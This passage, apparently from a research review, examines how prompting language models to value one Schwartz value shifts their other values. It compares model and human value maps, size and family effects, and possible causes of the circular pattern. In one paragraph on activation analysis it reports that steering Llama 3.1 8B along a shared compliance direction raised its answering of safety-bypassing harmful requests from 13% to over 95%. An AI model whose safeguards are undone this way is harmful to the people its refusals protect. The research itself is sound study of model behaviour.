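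| 129 British university students | 1 year | Universalism and benevolence swapped; achievement close to the centre of the map |
| 119 British university students | 3 months | Universalism and benevolence swapped; stimulation far from hedonism |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | Hedonism swapped with achievement and power; social universalism close to security |

In each group, the changes roughly followed Schwartz's circle. When one value became more important to a person, its neighbours tended to rise slightly and its opposites tended to fall. But the circle's two dimensions explained only 33% to 36% of the variation in the changes. In the three-month group, people who came to value stimulation more also tended to become less interested in hedonism (a correlation of −0.26), though the two values are neighbours.

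Three of the four groups used centred scores, which guarantee that some values fall when others rise. Bardi and colleagues point out that centring doesn't determine which values fall, so it can't by itself produce a circle.

The swap between universalism and benevolence helps in judging models. In people, a rise in universalism went with a fall in self-direction, even though the two are neighbours on the circle. Bardi and colleagues suggest that people who start to care more about equality or the environment think first of the personal freedom they will have to give up. If a model anchored on universalism scores lower on self-direction, it departs from Schwartz's order but may still be behaving like a person.

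#### Promoting one group of values

These people changed for many reasons at once, and nobody told them which value to prize. An experiment by Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, is much closer to value anchoring. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values. A control group then did a memory task, while the other students saw a made-up version of their fellow students' average ranking, with the four values of one higher-order group at the top, and read a short description of the kind of people who hold such values. Everyone then ranked 16 new values.

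The made-up rankings put the opposing values no lower than the unrelated ones, so they contained no clue about which values should fall. The table shows the average number of places each group of values gained or lost, excluding the nine students who suspected the study's purpose.

| Group promoted | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
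| Openness to change | **+2.40** | −0.49 | −1.76 | −0.30 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.12 | **+2.33** | −0.31 | −2.49 |
| Conservation | −2.17 | −0.59 | **+2.74** | +0.21 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.13 | −2.60 | +0.38 | **+2.34** |
| None (control) | +0.18 | −0.25 | +0.05 | −0.06 |

On average, the promoted group rose by 2.45 places, the opposing group fell by 2.26, and the two groups in between fell by 0.14. This closely fits the cosine prediction for four groups 90 degrees apart, which is 1, 0, −1 and 0. Ranking forces some values down when others go up, but that alone would have lowered each of the other three groups by about 0.8 places.

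This experiment is the best human benchmark for an anchored model, because it has a control group, a single promoted group of values, and a final measurement that repeats none of the promoted items. A researcher could give the same task to a model and compare the two tables, though only for four groups of values. The experiment also shares a weakness with value anchoring, since the students might have worked out what kind of person the description praised and answered accordingly.

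Maio and colleagues ran four more experiments in which they brought values to mind without promoting them, and mostly measured what people then did. Students primed with achievement, for instance, solved more of a puzzle and were less helpful to the experimenter, while priming with benevolence had the opposite effects. Other researchers have often failed to reproduce priming effects of this kind, so these results deserve less weight than those of the first experiment.

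### How strong the correlations should be

Procrustes analysis resizes the maps before comparing them, and the cosine proof shows that the size of an anchor's effect is removed even before that. Neither step measures whether a model's values are as strongly connected as a person's.

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) provides a rough human comparison. Its system uses a person's chat histories to estimate which values they express to friends, family or colleagues. Eighteen people contributed 79 chat logs, which the system split into 5,869 conversations. The table compares the correlations between values across these conversations with the cosine prediction and with the ten anchored GPT-4o profiles.

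| Circular distance | Cosine prediction | GPT-4o, ten anchors | Human chats | Human chats, within each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −0.31 | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.43 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.49 | −0.19 | −0.17 |

The human correlations fall steadily with distance around Schwartz's circle, as his theory predicts, but they are small. They barely change when differences between people are removed, so the same weak circular pattern appears when one person talks to different people.

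A single conversation reveals little about someone's values, and this noise makes these correlations smaller than they would be with better measurements. But a language model, Gemma 3 27B, rated the values in each conversation, skipping any for which it found no evidence, and the model's associations between values may have made the circle look stronger. Koo and colleagues checked the system's estimates against the participants' own impressions. When the system estimated that someone expressed a value more in one relationship than in another, the participants who took a side agreed 71% of the time. This supports the ratings of single values but doesn't test the correlations between them.

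Steinmetz and colleagues also found that opposing values were at most weakly negatively correlated in human questionnaire data. An anchored model that followed the cosine exactly would therefore have a perfect value map but far stronger correlations than any human population. Reporting the average correlation at each distance alongside the disparity would show this difference. If a model's opposing values correlate at −0.9, the people it simulates are much more single-minded than real ones, even if its disparity is low.

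## Differences between model sizes and model families

Two studies score each anchored model on how closely its value map matches the human map. Together they cover thirteen models, including four pairs that differ mainly in size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has eight billion.

### Four pairs of models

Rozen and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 in two sizes each, plus GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose sizes OpenAI and Google have not published. The table gives map disparities, where lower is better. The last two columns show results for prompts that told the model only the name of the person to answer as.

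| Model | Anchor, temperature 0 | Anchor, 0.7 | Name, temperature 0 | Name, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Llama 3.1 70B's anchored map is closer to the human one than the 8B model's, by 0.08 at temperature 0 and 0.06 at 0.7. The 70B model also does better than the 8B model with every other kind of prompt at both temperatures. But part of the anchored gap depends on how the questionnaire was presented, since the gap halved to 0.04 when the models received one item at a time.

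In Gemma 2, the smaller model's anchored map is closer than the 27B model's by 0.06 at both temperatures. But when the models answered as personas they had written themselves, the 27B model had the better map at both temperatures, so it isn't worse in general.

Yehudai and colleagues report similarity to the human map, so higher scores are better. Four of their seven models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). The table therefore gives two sizes, in billions of parameters.

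| Model | All parameters | Used per token | Similarity, equal weights | Similarity, with unanchored runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 | 3.6 | 73.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 | 5.1 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 8 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 | 11 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 13 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 22 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 70 | 84.4 | 88.4 |

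Under equal weights, the larger model does better than the smaller one by 4.9 points in Llama 3 and by 2.1 in GPT-OSS. It also does better in all five of the study's population mixtures, but the mixtures reuse the same runs, so they are not five independent tests.

Size therefore helps in three of four pairs, but Yehudai and colleagues conclude that neither size nor general benchmark performance consistently predicts similarity. Their numbers support this for total size, since the rank correlation between total parameters and similarity under equal weights is only 0.25, and GPT-OSS-120B scores below Llama 3 8B in every mixture.

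Total size may be the wrong measure, though. If the models are ranked by the parameters they use per token, the correlation rises to 0.93 under equal weights and is at least 0.79 in the other mixtures. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. But this pattern was noticed after the fact, and the two GPT-OSS models take the two lowest places, so something else about that family could explain much of it. Gemma 2, which uses all its parameters for every token, also doesn't fit the pattern. It would be worth testing on a family that has several sizes of both models that use all their parameters for every token and models that use only some.

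### Size against family

The two studies disagree on whether size or family matters more. In Yehudai and colleagues' results, Llama 3 averages 82.0 under equal weights and GPT-OSS averages 74.7, a gap of 7.3 points, which is larger than the gap between sizes in either family. In Rozen and colleagues' results, the average anchored disparity is 0.135 for both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so the only difference is between sizes.

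Model family matters much more when the prompt contains only a name, with Gemma 2 averaging 0.19 and Llama 3.1 averaging 0.52. An anchored map partly reflects the researcher's choice to place anchors all round the circle, so comparing families only with anchors could miss most of the differences between them.

### Why the thirteen models don't fit in one ranking

Similarity is 100 × (1 − disparity), so Yehudai and colleagues' equal-weight scores convert to disparities of 0.16 to 0.26, compared with Rozen and colleagues' 0.10 to 0.23. Merging the two lists doesn't establish that Llama 3.1 70B (0.10) has a better map than Llama 3 70B (0.16).

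However, one study uses nineteen values and the other ten. Swapping two neighbours on an otherwise perfect circle gives a disparity of about 0.01 with nineteen values and 0.07 with ten. A disparity of 0.16 on ten values may therefore come from two small mistakes, while 0.10 on nineteen could come from nearly every value being one step out of place. The studies also use different questionnaires, anchor wordings and human data.

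If the scores were correlations, as Yehudai and colleagues label them in the caption of their results table, their best model would have a disparity of 0.29 and their worst 0.46, and all seven would do worse than any anchored model in the other study. The scores more likely follow the formula, because they state it explicitly.

The direction of a difference between models is more likely to hold across studies than its size. Both studies tested an 8B and a 70B Llama, and the larger one did better in both. But the gap of 0.05 in the ten-value study is smaller than the drop in score from swapping two values, so a single misplaced pair could account for it.

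A researcher could remove the biggest obstacle by rescoring Rozen and colleagues' published answers on ten values and redrawing the maps, without running any model again.

### The puzzle of Gemma 2 9B

In Rozen and colleagues' study, Gemma 2 9B has one of the best value maps but the only anchored score curve that doesn't follow a sine wave. GPT-4's curve does follow one, but its value map is the worst of the six.

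A toy model shows how a good map can occur alongside an odd curve. In this model, the shifts depend only on the distance d from the anchor and equal cos(36° × d) + 0.5 × cos(72° × d). The second cosine completes two cycles around the circle and has half the amplitude of the first.

| Distance | Shift under an anchor | Correlation between values this far apart | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.50 | 1 | 1 |
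| 1 | +0.96 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.71 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1 |

The toy model lowers the values three steps away the most and the opposite value less, so its curve is not a single sine wave. The correlations still fall at every step, and the value map is a perfect circle. Each wave contributes to the correlations in proportion to the square of its height, so the second wave has a weight of only one fifth. A two-dimensional map has room only for the first wave, because each wave needs two dimensions.

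A second possibility is that the model answers as someone whose values differ from the anchor's. The map doesn't depend on which anchor produced which answers. If a model answered the power anchor like someone who values security, the security anchor like someone who values tradition, and so on in no fixed pattern, its curve could be flat even though its map was perfect.

At temperature 0.7, Gemma 2 9B has a disparity of 0.12 when the prompt gives only a surname and title, and 0.11 with an anchor. Its answers seem to vary in a roughly circular pattern whenever the persona changes, whatever the prompt says about values. A low disparity is therefore weak evidence that this model follows its anchors.

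Plotting the nineteen profiles separately would probably show whether the model follows the instruction. If each profile peaks at its own anchor, it does, and only the shape of the spillover is unusual. If many peak elsewhere, the model misreads the anchors.

GPT-4's mismatch is easier to understand, since an averaged curve can hide a value that is consistently in the wrong place. GPT-4o consistently misplaces security, but nobody has checked whether GPT-4 does too.

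### Default profiles by size

How far an anchor has to move a model depends on the model's default profile. Han, Choi and colleagues found that larger models differentiate more between values when they rate replies to real questions. The table shows the variance of the ten default scores, which is zero for a model that rates all values equally. The Llama variances are calculated from the scores that Han, Choi and colleagues list for each model.

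| Family | Variance of the default scores, by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.004; 70B: 0.046; 405B: 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.113; 1.5B: 0.002; 3B: 0.054; 7B: 0.108; 14B: 0.249 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 0.011; 12B: 0.045; 27B: 0.079 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.5B: 0.065; 7B: 0.018; 14B: 0.115 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores benevolence only 0.03 above power, while the 405B model scores it 1.13 above. An anchor on power therefore has a much larger gap to close in the 405B model.

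The smallest Qwen and DeepSeek models don't follow the pattern. Qwen2.5 0.5B ranks stimulation first and universalism last, as the 3B model does, while the 7B and 14B models rank security first and tradition last. The 0.5B model's high variance therefore doesn't come from the priorities that the two largest models share. The Llama comparison is also slightly flawed because the 70B and 405B models ran in a compressed 8-bit format and the 8B model ran in 16-bit.

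The pattern disappears on Schwartz's questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues' scores averaged over all anchors, which approximate a model's default when it answers as a person, have a variance of 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 for the 70B model, compared with 0.38 for humans. The smaller Llama has the more extreme priorities, and the two Gemma 2 models hardly differ (0.84 and 0.89). One plausible reason is that a questionnaire item states what the described person wants, so even a small model can distinguish power from kindness, whereas inferring a value from a reply to someone's personal problem is harder.

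Other work also suggests that default profiles depend heavily on the test. *STONIC* (2026) profiles open-weight models with four kinds of test. Universalism ranks second of the ten values on one test and ninth on another, although power comes last on three of the four. *STONIC* also finds that, for 14 models, the median rank correlation between a model's PVQ-40 profile and its free-text answers is only 0.04, a result highlighted in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026).

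The broadest comparison is *Do LLMs Have Values?*, which covers 23 closed and 83 open models. Each model answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey in 625 contexts. The researchers converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values and measured how far each model's profile is from the average human one. The twelve closed models in the main results table are 0.95 away on average, and the ten open ones, which are all small, are 0.75 away. The average distance between people is 0.53.

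The paper also concludes that larger, more capable models give more concentrated answers, but its table doesn't support this. The spread of answers averages 0.19 for the twelve closed models and 0.11 for the small open ones. The table lists 0.159 for the closed group, which is the average without Claude Opus 4.6 and is still higher than 0.11. Results within families are mixed. From the smallest model to the largest, the spread falls from 0.210 to 0.069 in Qwen2.5 but rises from 0.106 to 0.181 in Tencent's Hunyuan.

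Models differ much more between developers than between sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.51 from the human average and Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.61, while two sizes from the same family differ by about 0.2 at most.

### Newer models

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 and other recent models. Its prompts are favourable, neutral or hostile towards a value. The table shows the centred scores for power. It also shows how far scores rise under a favourable prompt or fall under a hostile one, averaged over all ten values.

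| Model | Power, neutral prompt | Power, favourable prompt | Average rise | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | −1.95 | −0.42 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.67 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude-4.5 | −1.77 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-3 | −1.41 | 2.42 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.7 | −1.66 | 2.21 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | −1.88 | 2.12 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Under neutral prompts the families look alike, and all six models score power very low. They differ in how much a prompt can change their scores. Gemini-3 and the Qwen models score power above 2 when the prompt favours it, while GPT-5.6 still scores it below zero. GPT-5.6's scores also change less than GPT-5.2's, so a newer model is not necessarily easier to steer.

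These scores cover only the value that each prompt targets, so they cannot show whether the other nine values follow the circle. No published study appears to have tested that on a model released in 2026. The newest models with evidence on spillover are Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS, from the summer of 2025. If later models resist anchors as GPT-5.6 does, their spillover may also be weaker, and a value map would not reveal it.

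### Comparing models fairly

A fair comparison uses the same questionnaire, anchors and item orders for every model, and several wordings. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models on a different pair of value scales and found that the models kept roughly the same rank order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Comparing the models' ranking under each wording is therefore safer than comparing single scores. If two models swap ranks from one wording to the next, the experiment hasn't shown a difference between them.

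Extra repeats of the same prompt add little. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability measure only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Each model needs its own runs without an anchor, since defaults can change a lot between versions with the same name. Han, Choi and colleagues found that Mistral Small's benevolence score rose from −0.22 in the September 2024 version to 0.92 in the January 2025 one, a bigger change than between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. Turning on reasoning also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benevolence score from 0.65 to 0.95. A report should therefore give the exact version and the reasoning setting.

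Two sizes per family are too few to show how default priorities change with model size. In Qwen2.5, these priorities appear to weaken with size between the 0.5B and 3B models, but to strengthen between the 3B and 14B models. Three sizes from the same generation are a sensible minimum, preferably without the very smallest.

Base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, are harder to include. If a prompt tells a base model to "answer as a person" who values power, the model may continue the text with more instructions. One solution is to write the anchor and the questionnaire item as a passage that ends just before the answer, then measure the probability the model gives to each of the six ratings. The chat version should get the same passage, or the effect of the format will look like an effect of training. Comparing the two versions matters because *Do LLMs Have Values?* found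 that instruction tuning moved Qwen's default profile towards the human average but moved those of early Llama models in a quite different direction.

It would also help to check whether each model can tell the values apart. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked models which of the ten values a concrete situation expresses. The models' first choice was right 68% of the time, and their first three choices included the right value 89% of the time. How badly they confused particular values varied between model versions. A model that can't distinguish tradition from conformity will probably respond to both anchors in the same way, making its value map look worse for a reason that has little to do with its size.

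Three families with three sizes each, in base and chat versions, make 18 models. With 304 distinct prompts per model, the whole experiment needs 5,472 completed questionnaires, or about 312,000 answers on the PVQ-RR, compared with more than five million questions in Yehudai and colleagues' study. Even 18 models is a small sample for statistical tests. Didenko and colleagues warn that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

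## Possible causes of the circular pattern and how to tell them apart

If an anchored model's scores fall steadily with distance from the anchored value, the model may have learned how human values fit together. Rozen and colleagues favour this reading, since a model that answers as one coherent person has to know which values go together. The pattern could also arise because the anchor phrase resembles the items for neighbouring values, or because the model confuses neighbouring values, remembers Schwartz's theory from its training text, or is just following the instruction. Several of these causes can operate at once, so it matters how much of the pattern each could produce.

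### Similar wording

Rozen and colleagues anchor one kind of conformity with the phrase "obeying all rules and laws". This phrase is closer in meaning to the PVQ-RR item about a person who wants a secure and stable country than to the item about a person who wants to have a good time. A model that rated every item by its resemblance to the anchor would therefore score societal security above hedonism, as the circle predicts, even if it had learned nothing about what law-abiding people are like.

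In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the circle is already in the text of the PVQ-RR. They gave the 57 items to embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. No model answered a question or played a person. They then compared the 171 correlations between the nineteen values with those of human respondents in 49 countries, using the same data set as Rozen and colleagues. For the best of the five embedding models, the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.74, so the text alone accounts for 55% of the variance in the human correlations. The value map was roughly a circle, with universalism opposite power and self-direction opposite conformity.

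Raw embeddings of questionnaire items rarely correlate negatively, because the items share a format and a style. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtract the average of all 57 embeddings from each item. Like centring, this makes the nineteen values add up to zero, so their correlations must average roughly −1/18 regardless of the items' content. Which pairs correlate negatively still depends on the text.

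Anchored models seem to match the human map more closely than the text alone does. After Procrustes fitting, the embedding map and the human map had cosine similarities of 0.88 on one dimension and 0.82 on the other. That implies a disparity of at least 0.23, and about 0.28 if both dimensions count equally. Rozen and colleagues' anchored models had an average disparity of 0.15, and the worst scored 0.23. The comparison is rough because the studies may have drawn their maps with different settings.

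The embedding result also doesn't show that shared vocabulary produces the circle. Embedding models learn from human writing, so they place texts close together when people use them in similar ways, even if the texts share few words. A model that answers by similarity of meaning may already encode a good deal of information about values.

Simple text matching doesn't easily explain the effect of a negated anchor. "You value power" and "you do not value power" share nearly all their words, so a model that only matches text should raise its power score in both cases. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment by Hyland and colleagues, the persona who does not value power scored well below the neutral one on power. Yehudai and colleagues provide evidence from outside the questionnaire. They tested their prompts on yes-or-no statements that weren't written to measure Schwartz's values. In Qwen3-235B, the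 agreement patterns for openness to change correlated negatively with those for conservation, and the patterns for self-enhancement correlated negatively with those for self-transcendence. This result covers only the four higher-order groups.

A researcher can check the influence of wording without running the anchored model again. An embedding model can score the similarity between each of Rozen and colleagues' 20 anchor phrases and each of the 57 items, giving 1,140 scores. Averaging these scores by distance around Schwartz's circle gives the curve that a model would produce if it only matched wording. If the anchored model's curve is no closer to the circle than this one, there is little reason to think the model does more than match wording.

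### Confusion of neighbouring values

A model that can't distinguish achievement from power will raise both when the prompt mentions either. Chetvergov and colleagues measured this kind of confusion in their recognition test of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. Neighbouring values made up 50.9% of the errors, compared with 24.4% expected by chance given how often each model uses each label. Opposite values made up 6.4%, compared with 10.8% expected by chance.

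The errors follow the circle, but there are too few of them to produce the whole pattern. Across the 20 model runs in the main analysis, the chosen value was right for 68.3% of the texts and wrong for 30.8%. Each of the two neighbours received about 7.8% of the answers, each value two to four steps away about 2.2%, and the opposite value 2.0%. If a model raised only the value it took the anchor to mean, and misread anchors at these rates, each neighbour would rise 11% as much as the anchored value, averaged over many runs. If the model also misread the questionnaire items at these rates, the figure would be about 23%. In GPT-4o's averaged results, the neighbours rose 47% as much as the anchored value, and the cosine predicts 81%.

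Confusion also can't lower a value's raw score. It slightly raises the opposite value's score, so a real fall in that score must have another cause.

The direction of the errors allows a further test. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. If a model reads universalism items as benevolence, a benevolence anchor should raise universalism much more than a universalism anchor raises benevolence. The table compares three such one-way errors with the GPT-4o shifts that Han, Choi and colleagues measured, after subtracting each value's average shift over the ten anchors.

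| Value in the text → value the models chose | Error rate | Reverse error rate | GPT-4o: shift that confusion predicts to be larger | GPT-4o: shift that it predicts to be smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism → benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | +0.43 (universalism, benevolence anchor) | +0.35 (benevolence, universalism anchor) |
| Conformity → security | 16.5% | 1.9% | +0.38 (conformity, security anchor) | +0.04 (security, conformity anchor) |
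| Tradition → conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | −0.02 (tradition, conformity anchor) | +0.59 (conformity, tradition anchor) |

Conformity and security behave as confusion predicts, tradition and conformity show the opposite pattern, and universalism and benevolence hardly differ. This is weak evidence, since the error rates come from other models and vary widely between them. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 26B made few errors. Those models' prompts also gave only the names of the values, whereas most anchors include a definition, which should reduce confusion.

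Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings. Two people who read the same text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. Since the circle is a continuum, even a reader who understood it perfectly would hesitate between neighbouring values.

The control is to run the recognition test on the model the researcher wants to anchor. The model sees the 57 questionnaire items in random order, with definitions of all the values, and names the value behind each item. The researcher then recalculates the anchored score curve without the pairs of values the model confused. Another model's error rates can't be used instead, even if it is from the same family, because Chetvergov and colleagues found that models in the same family had error patterns no more alike than models from different families.

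### Recall of Schwartz's theory

Schwartz published his theory in 1992, and Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the PVQ-RR is openly available online and may have been in their models' training text. A model that recognized the questionnaire could work out the expected answers from the published circle. Its profile would match the circle, but the experiment would test its memory of Schwartz's theory rather than its grasp of how a power-hungry person thinks.

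Memory of the items is the easier part to control for. Paraphrasing them helps a little, but a capable model will probably recognize "it matters to her to look after those close to her" as a benevolence item. New items about concrete behaviour are safer. A tradition item could describe a woman who cooks the same dish every year on the date her grandmother did, and a power item could describe a man who dislikes any meeting he isn't chairing.

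New items need to be tested on people first, as Han, Choi and colleagues did with the replies in their test. Their GPT-4o results are also the best evidence so far against recall of the items, because no item came from Schwartz's questionnaire and the average shifts still mostly declined with distance around the circle.

Even with new items, a model can still draw on the theory, because an anchor that names "power" or "benevolence" may be enough of a hint. Cases where human data depart from the theory can help detect this. In Bardi and colleagues' data, a rise in universalism accompanied a fall in its neighbour self-direction, and in the German data from GESIS, power was associated more with stimulation than with its neighbour security. A model that reproduces the theory should follow the circle in both cases, while one that has learned from people's behaviour should depart from it.

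GPT-4o's results are inconclusive for both pairs. A universalism anchor raised self-direction by 0.17 more than the average anchor did, as the theory predicts. But relative to the average anchor, a power anchor raised security by only 0.06 and lowered stimulation by only 0.06. The rest of the table doesn't look like recitation of the published circle, which should produce ten fairly regular profiles. Most of GPT-4o's profiles fitted the circle poorly.

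### Compliance with the instruction

Developers train chat models to do what a prompt asks. But an instruction to answer as someone who values power doesn't mention hedonism or tradition, so literal compliance alone would produce the anchor-only toy profile, not a circle. Compliance can raise the anchored value's score, but the order of the other values must have another cause.

Han and colleagues used models' internal activations to separate what a value prompt adds from what a model does without one. They gave each model 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt that named a value. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply expressed the value. For prompted and unprompted replies separately, the researchers took the difference between the model's average activations for replies that expressed the value and for those that didn't, which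 gave two directions for each value. They then decomposed each pair of directions into an axis that the two share and an axis on which they differ.

The circle appears in the axes that prompted and unprompted replies share. In Qwen2.5 7B, two dimensions capture 72.5% of the variation among the ten shared axes, compared with 22% for ten random directions at right angles to one another, and values from the same higher-order group lie close together. The same analysis found no circle in the difference axes. If compliance created the circle, we would expect to find it in the difference axes rather than the shared ones.

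The 72.5% shows that the shared axes nearly fit on a flat map, but not that Schwartz's order appears on it. Han and colleagues tested the order separately with Procrustes analysis. Each score in the table is 1 minus the disparity, so 1 is a perfect fit to Schwartz's circle.

| Model | Four groups: shared axes | Four groups: random directions | Ten values: shared axes | Ten values: random directions | Ten values: shuffled labels |
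|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

For the ten values, two of the three models fit no better than random directions, to two decimal places. All three fit better than shuffled labels, but the two-halves toy model would tend to do so too. Even the best fit, 0.29, corresponds to a disparity of 0.71, far worse than the 0.10 to 0.23 that Rozen and colleagues found in questionnaire answers. The internal evidence therefore gives modest support for the four broad groups and very little information about the order of values within them.

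To isolate what prompting adds, Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. On one benchmark, with system prompts designed to break Llama 3.1 8B's safety training, adding the average difference to the model's activations raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 13% to over 95%. Han and colleagues interpret this shared part as a general mechanism for complying with prompts. But the same change lowered Llama's accuracy on a test of simple formatting and wording rules from 0.30 to 0.15, so it doesn't improve every kind of instruction following. The shared part looks more like a tendency to go along with a role. Because it is much the same for all ten values, it can't explain their circular order.

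Compliance with the prompt contributes a lot to the height of the anchored value. When Han and colleagues added the prompted direction to Qwen2.5 7B's activations, the targeted value rose by an average of 2.44 points on the English questionnaire. It still rose by 1.31 points after they removed everything the prompted direction shared with the unprompted one. The unprompted direction raised the value by 1.86 points, but by only 0.23 after they removed what it shared with the prompted one. If anchoring works the same way, more than half of the rise in the anchored value may be unrelated to how the model expresses that value unprompted. An unusually high score for the anchored value, with modest scores for the neighbouring values, would then be a sign of compliance.

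One control is to ask the model to answer as an ordinary person who values power more than most people do and is otherwise typical. If achievement still rises and universalism still falls, the model is doing more than following the instruction. Another option is to describe the person's behaviour without naming the value. Han and colleagues wrote prompts like this for a different purpose. One, for achievement, describes someone who seeks out difficult tasks and sets demanding objectives.

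### A learned structure of values

The remaining possibility is that a model has learned from human writing which values go together, and applies this when it plays a person. If so, the structure should also appear when nobody tells the model to value anything. *Steering Geometry* tests this on the model's activations, using Schwartz's nineteen values plus objectivity.

The study uses about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer. For each value, it calculates a direction from the difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of answer. It then compares the similarity of each of the 190 pairs of directions with the cosine prediction. The table shows the rank correlations for Qwen3.5 9B before and after instruction tuning.

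| How the direction was found | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference after splitting activations into sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Average difference between activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations, with no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Optimizing for the desired answer | 0.11 | 0.06 |

A base model has had no training in following instructions, yet it matches the circle more closely than instruction-tuned models do. This is further evidence that the circular order doesn't come from compliance with instructions. Anchoring studies use instruction-tuned models, so their results may reflect a weaker version of the structure.

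Agreement with the circle also grows with model size. In the Qwen3.5 base models it rises from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion, and in Gemma 3 from 0.13 at 1 billion to 0.41 at 12 billion. But larger models also memorize more of their training text, so the trend could come from recall just as easily as from a learned structure. Paraphrasing all the questions and answers left the simple average-difference method at 0.46, so the surface wording doesn't explain the agreement.

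Overlapping labels may inflate these numbers. Most of the examples come from 9,324 arguments that annotators had labelled with values, often several per argument. These arguments became 25,517 examples, so a typical one supplies examples for two or three values. If people tend to label the same argument with both achievement and power, the directions for those values will be similar partly because they come from the same texts. When the researchers gave priority to arguments with a single label, the best score in the table fell from 0.51 to 0.31, although the score for the raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. About half of the examples in that test still had more than one label, so some overlap remained.

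*Steering Geometry* also tests spillover directly by adding each value's direction to the activations in turn and measuring how often the model picks the answers that express the other nineteen. Steering toward one value raises compatible values and lowers opposing ones, and the average effect declines with distance. For the methods based on activation differences, the rank correlation between closeness and average effect is 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen3.5 9B and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B. These rises and falls are relative because the study first subtracts the average effect of each direction and the average gain of each measured value, so an opposing value that seems to fall may only have risen less than the others.

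A high score for the anchored value is no evidence of a wider value structure, because a method can push a model toward one value without engaging any such structure. In Qwen3.5 9B, methods that optimize for the desired answer raised the targeted value by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, not much less than the 9.4 to 11.7 points from methods based on activation differences. But the optimized directions hardly matched the circle, and their effects on the other values barely declined with distance from the target.

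Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, conclude, by contrast, that models' values are structured quite differently from human values. They asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions such as "Should I always be nice to others?" while the models played invented people with a name, a job and a personality type. They also amplified single features of the models' internal activity. An algorithm then used the answers to infer a causal graph of how 17 traits influence one another. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory.

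A good graph should predict which other traits change when a role or a feature changes one trait. The table shows how often traits changed in new tests when a graph predicted a change and when it did not.

| Model and method | Model's own graph: expected to change | Model's own graph: not expected to | Reference graph: expected to change | Reference graph: not expected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, role | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
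| Gemma 2B, feature | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, role | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
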